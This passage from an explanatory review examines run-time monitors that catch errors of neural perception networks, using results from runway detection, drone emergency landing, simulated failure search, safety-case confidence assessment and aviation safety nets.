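| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, Residual Hazard falls by about half, but the monitors reject 41% of the images, including 39% of those that the network gets right. The error rate among accepted images falls from 20.2% to about 17.7%, so the accepted answers passed to the rest of the aircraft's software are only slightly more reliable than before.

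Most of the real improvement comes from the OMS monitor. It rejects about 88 wrong answers, compared with the 47 expected from random rejection at the same rate. The ODD monitor rejects about 102 against an expected 92, and the OOD monitor about 91 against 85. Differences that small could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two makes the system reject another 13% of all images, but the accepted answers become no more reliable.

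Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because the gain of a combination nearly matches the sum of the individual gains. The three monitors' individual gains add up to 0.127, and their combined gain is 0.097. Three monitors that caught errors independently, at the same individual rates, would together gain about 0.102. Random monitors would also overlap very little, so I don't think the combined gain is evidence that each monitor finds a different kind of error.

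The paper gives the network's error rate as 20.2% of test images, which seems inconsistent with its recall of 0.781. Every image contains exactly one runway, so the error rate should be at least 21.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it is too small to change the comparison between monitors much.

### Results on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions to the test images: extra brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise. They applied each at three severities, which produced 15 altered copies of the test set. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruptions and they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows selected results.

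| Corruption and severity | Hazard without monitor | OOD: Safety Gain | OOD: Availability Cost | OMS: Safety Gain | OMS: Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 1 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Fog, 3 | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Defocus blur, 2 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Defocus blur, 3 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Gaussian noise, 2 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.037 | 0.146 |
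| Gaussian noise, 3 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

Under strong defocus blur or strong Gaussian noise, the OOD monitor removes all the hazard. Its Safety Gain and Availability Cost add up to 1, which means it rejects every image. The monitor detects the corruption but does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so at the second severity of defocus blur it discards all the network's answers, including the 58% that are right.

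That can still be useful in operation, where corrupted images would be mixed with ordinary ones. Suppose one image in ten has the strongest noise and the rest resemble the ordinary test set. The network would be wrong on 26% of images overall. The OOD monitor would gain about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for random rejection at the same rate. Errors among accepted images would fall to 20%. The monitor's value therefore depends on how often images are corrupted, and Dario and colleagues expect corruption to be relatively rare.

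The OMS monitor does badly under noise. At the strongest severity it rejects 6% of the wrong answers and 46% of the correct ones, so its alarms are worse than random. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness on corrupted images to its dependence on the network, whose activations the corruption also disturbs. A more specific reason may be that the monitor has no activations to check when the network finds no runway, since its boxes describe the activations behind each detection. If so, it could help to treat an empty output as an alarm, because the ODD requires a fully visible runway.

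Real threats may look different from these five corruptions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) found that monitors perform less well when developers have to choose the rejection threshold without knowing the threat in advance, and that adding generic examples of threats can make them worse. The runway study's OOD monitor is set without knowledge of the threat, because its limits come only from the training images. Those limits may be too narrow, though. With the paper's example cut-off of 1% at both ends of all four properties, the monitor should reject at most about 8% of images like the training ones. It rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, perhaps because 22 runways do not show enough variety.

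### How far the comparison with chance is fair

Comparing the ODD monitor with random rejection assumes that a correct answer outside the ODD is worth keeping. Dario and colleagues reject that assumption, since a network should not receive inputs from conditions it was not designed for. On this view, much of the ODD monitor's Availability Cost comes from enforcing the specification. The same argument covers some of the OOD monitor's rejections. The specification requires clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset has no weather information, so the ODD monitor cannot enforce this condition. When the OOD monitor rejects a foggy image, it is partly enforcing the specification in the ODD monitor's place.

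Even after the ODD check, the OOD monitor still does no better than chance on ordinary images. The network is wrong on 19.6% of the images that pass the ODD check. Adding the OOD monitor rejects another 14% of the test set, and the network is wrong on about 19% of those. When the OMS monitor follows the ODD check instead, the network is wrong on 39% of the additional rejections.

Dario and colleagues chose four simple image properties to illustrate the principle of OOD monitoring, and say that more complex methods exist. A monitor that interpreted the content of the image might do better, so the result is stronger evidence against this detector than against OOD monitors in general. They also write that availability is still too low with all three kinds of monitor for deployment in safety-critical systems.

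How much availability a landing system needs depends on what the aircraft does after a rejection, but the study scores each image separately. One rejected image may matter little if the next arrives a fraction of a second later, whereas a long run of rejections could force the crew to abandon the approach. As in the driving simulation, measuring how much the alarms disrupt landings would require scoring whole landings.

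## What a safety argument for learned perception needs

An authority that approves a flight wants to know how a monitor's performance affects the safety of people on the ground. The group has worked this out most fully for a delivery drone that must make an emergency landing in a city.

### From a falling drone to a requirement on perception

In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) consider a 7 kg drone that carries a defibrillator across a city at a height of about 120 metres. If it fell, it would hit the ground at 48.5 m/s. European rules let light drones fly without prior permission if they stay away from people, and treat the heaviest ones much like crewed aircraft. This drone is between these categories, so its operator must complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a procedure published by a group of aviation authorities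 in 2019.

The operator first works out a ground risk class from 1 to 8, using the drone's size, its impact energy and the population density. The defibrillator drone is in class 6. Approved mitigations can lower the class, and whatever risk remains determines how much the operator must prove about the whole system. SORA recognises three kinds of mitigation on the ground, and Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet find that none solves the problem over a city:

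- Flying only over thinly populated ground is impossible there.
- A parachute makes a direct hit on a person much less severe, but a drone that drifts down onto a busy road can still cause a crash with several deaths.
- An emergency response plan comes too late, because the crash would follow almost immediately.

Without a better mitigation, nearly every part of the drone needs evidence of high integrity, which may be prohibitively expensive. Guerin and colleagues therefore propose that a drone should also earn credit under SORA for finding a safe landing zone from live data. To earn any credit, the system must choose zones without high-risk areas in the actual operating conditions, including the city, height and season. For more credit, it must also allow for wind, delays and single failures.

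The proposed evidence also has three levels. At the lowest, the operator only has to declare that the system meets the requirement. At the middle level, the operator tests it on public datasets and on video from the place of operation, which the authority verifies. The highest level adds validation by a third party and tests across a wide range of light and weather conditions.

Recognising a road in a live image takes a neural network whose correct behaviour nobody can specify rigorously. The proposal therefore requires a run-time monitor, from the middle level upwards, for any function that relies on machine learning. The proposal's requirements are the researchers' suggestions and were not part of the 2019 procedure. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) instead treats autonomous landing as part of the emergency response plan,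 so researchers do not agree on which mitigation it is.

### Three monitors for a landing zone

A year later the same three researchers built and tested such a system. In Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, a network labels every pixel of an aerial image as road, building, tree and so on. The software discards any point with a road, a car or a building inside a safety radius of 2 metres, which it enlarges by a factor of 1.7 to cover errors in the estimated height and camera angle. It then ranks the remaining candidate zones by a hazard score:

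H = ½ H_s + ½ H_d.

H_s depends on what covers the zone. Low vegetation scores 0, people 1, unidentified background 2 and trees 3, and the software averages these scores by area and divides by 3. People score low because the drone comes down by parachute. Trees score high because they hide whatever is underneath. H_d is 1 when the nearest forbidden pixel is 2 metres away and falls to 0 at 6 metres. A zone that is three quarters grass and one quarter trees, with a road 4 metres away, has H_s = 0.25 and H_d = 0.5, so H = 0.375.

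When the researchers ran these steps on the correct labels of the training images, they found no errors. The danger therefore lay in the network's labels, and they combined three monitors to check them:

- **Local resolution enhancement.** The network normally works on a shrunken image, because the full one takes about a minute. The monitor runs the network again on a full-resolution patch around the candidate and rejects the zone if a forbidden category appears.
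- **Classification hierarchy.** If several labels for a pixel score above a threshold, the monitor replaces them with the narrowest group that contains them all. A pixel that could be a tree or a person becomes "safe". One that could be a tree or a road becomes "any", and the monitor rejects the zone.
- **Monte Carlo dropout.** The monitor runs the network ten times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. For each label it takes the mean score plus three standard deviations, so that an unstable score for "road" counts as a high one.

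If the monitor rejects a candidate, the drone tries the next one. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

Guerin and colleagues tested the system on 70 images, unaltered and with five kinds of corruption. They gave a zone a true hazard of 1 if it contained any forbidden pixel and at most 0.5 otherwise. In the table, the network's gain is the reduction in hazard compared with opening the parachute on the spot, and the monitors' gain is the further reduction from adding them. The recall columns refer to unsafe candidates.

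| Images | Network's gain | Added by local resolution alone | Added by all three monitors | Recall, local resolution alone | Recall, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.502 | 0.144 | 0.132 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| Brightness | 0.396 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.863 | 0.944 |
| Fog | 0.327 | 0.099 | 0.067 | 0.657 | 0.813 |
| Motion blur | 0.321 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.941 | 0.966 |
| Shifted pixels | 0.500 | 0.134 | 0.053 | 0.695 | 0.821 |
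| Pixel trap | 0.519 | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.858 | 0.907 |

The three monitors together caught more unsafe zones than local resolution alone in every row, but they never made the landing safer on average. They also rejected more good zones, 21% on unaltered images against 10.5% for local resolution alone. Monte Carlo dropout took more than 30 seconds per image and changed little, perhaps because this network has only two layers in which neurons can be switched off. The classification hierarchy improved on local resolution only for the brightened images.

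Rejecting a good zone is risky because the parachute is a poor fallback. On unaltered images, the best combination reduced the average hazard by 0.65, so the average for parachute landings must have been at least 0.65. Since a landing clear of forbidden pixels scores at most 0.5, at least 30% of the parachute landings must have touched a road, a car or a building.

The results fall far short of the 2021 requirements. Local resolution alone accepted 18% of the unsafe candidates on unaltered images. Even if the drone had chosen a safe zone in all 70 images, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on similar images is below about 4%. The evidence would be weaker if some of the images came from the same video.

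The tested system also leaves out wind. The 2021 paper calls for a buffer that allows for parachute drift, but the system stops counting distance as a hazard beyond 6 metres. A parachute that sinks at 5 m/s from 50 metres in a 5 m/s wind drifts about 50 metres.

### Which errors are dangerous, and when

Most monitors treat all errors alike. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues suggest using the hazard analysis to identify which errors matter in each system state, an approach they consider unexplored for monitors of learned perception. They cite two studies as starting points. Dreossi and colleagues searched for the states in which a failure of a car's obstacle detector breaks a safety rule, and found that it does so only at certain speeds and distances. Salay and colleagues worked out how severe the consequences are when a classifier confuses one class with another.

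The factory robot's braking rule suggests what the first idea could add. A car at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If the network misses a pedestrian 60 metres away in one frame, there is still time to detect them in a later frame, but at 12 metres there is almost none. A monitor that took stopping distance into account could tolerate more doubt about distant objects than near ones, which should reduce false alarms.

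The monitor needs the distance to a pedestrian, which is difficult to get because the network may have missed that person. The car's speed comes from other sensors, and a laser could supply the distance to whatever is ahead. For the drone, height and wind would determine how close to the landing zone a mislabelled road must be to matter.

The drone's classification hierarchy already applies part of this idea, since it is based on Salay's method and ignores confusion between two safe labels. But it uses the same rules regardless of height or wind.

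### What to do after an alarm

In most studies, these monitors only raise an alarm. A well-known design for learned controllers also switches to a simpler controller that engineers can trust. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that this design carries over easily to perception, because even a simple controller needs the positions of pedestrians, and in many applications only the learned model can provide them. Handing over to a human driver is risky when there are only seconds to react, and stopping the car can be dangerous in traffic.

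Some alarms allow a better response, such as filtering a noisy image, switching to a backup sensor or giving a less specific answer. If the network gives "car" and "truck" similar scores, "vehicle" may be specific enough for the planner. A local resolution monitor like the drone's could also let the system re-examine only a small area, which takes far less computation than processing the whole image in detail.

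None of these helps when the network confidently misreads a clear image and no other source provides the same information. The survey calls for more research on how to bring such systems back to safety. Until there is an answer, a safety argument has to include the danger of the fallback itself, as the drone study did by scoring the danger of the parachute.

### Searching for failures in simulation

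The drone requirements call for tests in many conditions, but the conditions can combine in too many ways for engineers to try them all. *SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for dangerous combinations by altering the camera images of a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. It offers 175 alterations, drawn from 15 categories, such as smoke or water on the lens, at various intensities. Applying just two of them, in either order, gives up to about 30,000 cases.

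The tool searches with a genetic algorithm. It tries a set of combinations, keeps the more promising ones, and mixes and changes them to produce the next set. The simulator applies each selected combination to every frame of a drive and records any hazard. According to the abstract of *SiMOOD*, this finds a set of hazards at least ten times faster.

In one simulated drive the car hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke, and in another it hit a fallen tree that the detector had missed. Condensation on the lens caused a false detection. The researchers also found pairs of alterations that were harmless separately but caused a hazard together, even at lower intensity. Applying two alterations in a different order could also change the outcome. A test plan that varies one condition at a time would miss both effects.

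The experiments used one detector and variations on one fixed scenario. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) describe a newer tool with more than 30 alterations, some of which change during the drive. The tool can also search over the driving scenario and the alterations together.

Simulation catches some problems that tests on stored images miss. The survey cites work by Haq and colleagues in which several safety violations appeared only when the network was driving a simulated vehicle. But a search for failures does not measure how often they would occur on real roads, and a search that finds none may have missed them.

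The realism of simulated images matters too. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) compares searches with and without a generative network that makes simulated scenes more realistic. The average overlap between predicted and true car areas was 0.54 on images found with the generative network and 0.78 on those found without it. Tests on plain simulator images may therefore miss weaknesses, although a generative network can also introduce flaws that no camera would produce.

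### How much confidence the argument deserves

Engineers collect evidence of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Jenn (2022) explains in *Assurance cases* that a GSN diagram links a goal to a strategy for supporting it, to sub-goals, and finally to solutions, which supply the evidence. For the drone, the top goal might be "the drone does not land on a busy road", with one sub-goal about the network and another about its monitor.

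The diagram shows how the argument is structured, but not how much confidence it deserves. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche (2015) distinguish doubt about whether evidence is trustworthy from doubt about whether it is appropriate to the claim. A well-run test on summer images is trustworthy, but it is weak evidence for a claim about performance in winter.

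To express such doubts, the group uses belief functions, which come from Dempster-Shafer theory. An expert divides a total of 1 between belief that a claim is true (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u):

b + d + u = 1.

With no evidence at all, u is 1. A single probability, such as 0.5, would not distinguish this from strong evidence on both sides.

Wang, Guiochet and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, developed rules for carrying these values up the diagram. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, refine the approach by writing the link between premises and conclusion as logical expressions and attaching uncertainty to each expression. Suppose a conclusion needs both of two premises, and let r be the belief that the two together are sufficient. If the assessments are independent,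 and the conclusion certainly fails when either premise does, Dempster-Shafer theory gives

b = r × b₁ × b₂

d = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

and u is whatever remains.

Using invented values for the drone, suppose an expert gives b₁ = 0.8 and d₁ = 0.05 for the claim that the network recognises roads well enough, and b₂ = 0.6 and d₂ = 0.1 for the claim that the monitor catches enough of the remaining errors. With r = 0.9, belief in the conclusion is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, disbelief is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145, and uncertainty is 0.423. About three quarters of the missing belief is uncertainty, which more testing might reduce, and the rest is disbelief. The 0.6 is the expert's belief in the claim about the monitor, which is different from the monitor's recall, since an expert could be almost certain that a monitor has poor recall.

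The product shrinks quickly in a long argument. Ten necessary premises with a belief of 0.95 each give only 0.60, even if r is 1. Independence is also doubtful for the drone, because the same 70 images tested both the network and its monitors. If those images are unrepresentative, the support for both premises weakens together, which the simple formula does not account for.

The values come from experts' answers to questions and are hard to check against experience because serious accidents are rare. Idmessaoud and colleagues also offer a qualitative version that avoids numerical values. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (2026), from outside the group, uses probabilities only after the argument has been shown to be logically sound and has survived attempts to refute it. The probabilities then help to decide where more evidence is worth gathering. This seems the safer way to use the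 group's method too, since the example above is more useful for finding which premise needs work than for deciding whether the drone may fly.

Much of the group's earlier work concerned conventional systems. *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case*, for example, examines a railway signalling standard that recommends development techniques without explaining how they lead to the safety objectives. In 2022 the group tried its method on an argument for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that contains neural networks. *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024) applies a related method to the robustness of machine-learning models.

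The drone studies contain no such assessment, so nobody has yet worked through this section's example from hazard to confidence value. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* acknowledges that no systematic method exists for building these safety cases for systems such as autonomous vehicles.

### Aviation guidance and safety nets

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what developers of learned components should show. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the guidance extends the usual development process with stages for training a model and verifying what it has learned. Developers need measurable bounds on how well the model generalises, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain, including rare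 cases.

The drone proposal has similar aims but requires less. It relies on tests in the intended conditions and a monitor, without a bound on the error rate or a formal specification. The specification is the hardest of EASA's requirements for a camera network to meet. Certification is still within reach for some camera systems. Christensen and colleagues cite work that made a runway-sign classifier compatible with existing processes up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality, but they add that the standard methods are insufficient above that level.

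Christensen and colleagues propose a different approach, which they call a safety net. They apply it to simplified versions of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance family that includes ACAS Xu. The original design looks up its advice in a table. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres takes more than 2 GB, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB of memory. A neural network can store most of the advice in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

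A safety net deals with the errors as follows:

1. Developers train the network to reproduce the table.
2. They run it on every entry and compare its answer with the table's.
3. They keep the entries it gets wrong in a small exception table.
4. In flight, the system checks the exception table first and uses the network only if the current situation is not there.

The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. With the exceptions included, the horizontal system shrank almost a thousandfold and the vertical one more than tenfold. The combined system gives the right answer at every point on the table's grid, but between those points this is guaranteed only if the system rounds each measured situation to a grid point. An earlier version also used formal verification to cover continuous regions.

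Christensen and colleagues say in one place that EASA requires this complete correctness, and in another that it goes beyond what EASA requires. The discrepancy matters because a camera network cannot achieve complete correctness. A safety net needs a full table of correct answers and a set of inputs small enough to check one by one. Collision avoidance has both, since it needs only a handful of input numbers. Camera images have no such table, and there are far too many possible images to check.

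Developers could store the images that a network got wrong in testing, but a camera would almost never produce exactly the same image again. A useful exception table would have to match similar images, and somebody would have to decide how similar they must be. SENA's distance thresholds had the same problem.

Safety nets could still protect a later stage of a system that uses cameras. If a camera network estimated another aircraft's position, a safety net could guarantee that the avoidance advice matched the estimate. But the advice could still be unsafe if the estimate were wrong, so the camera network would need its own monitor.
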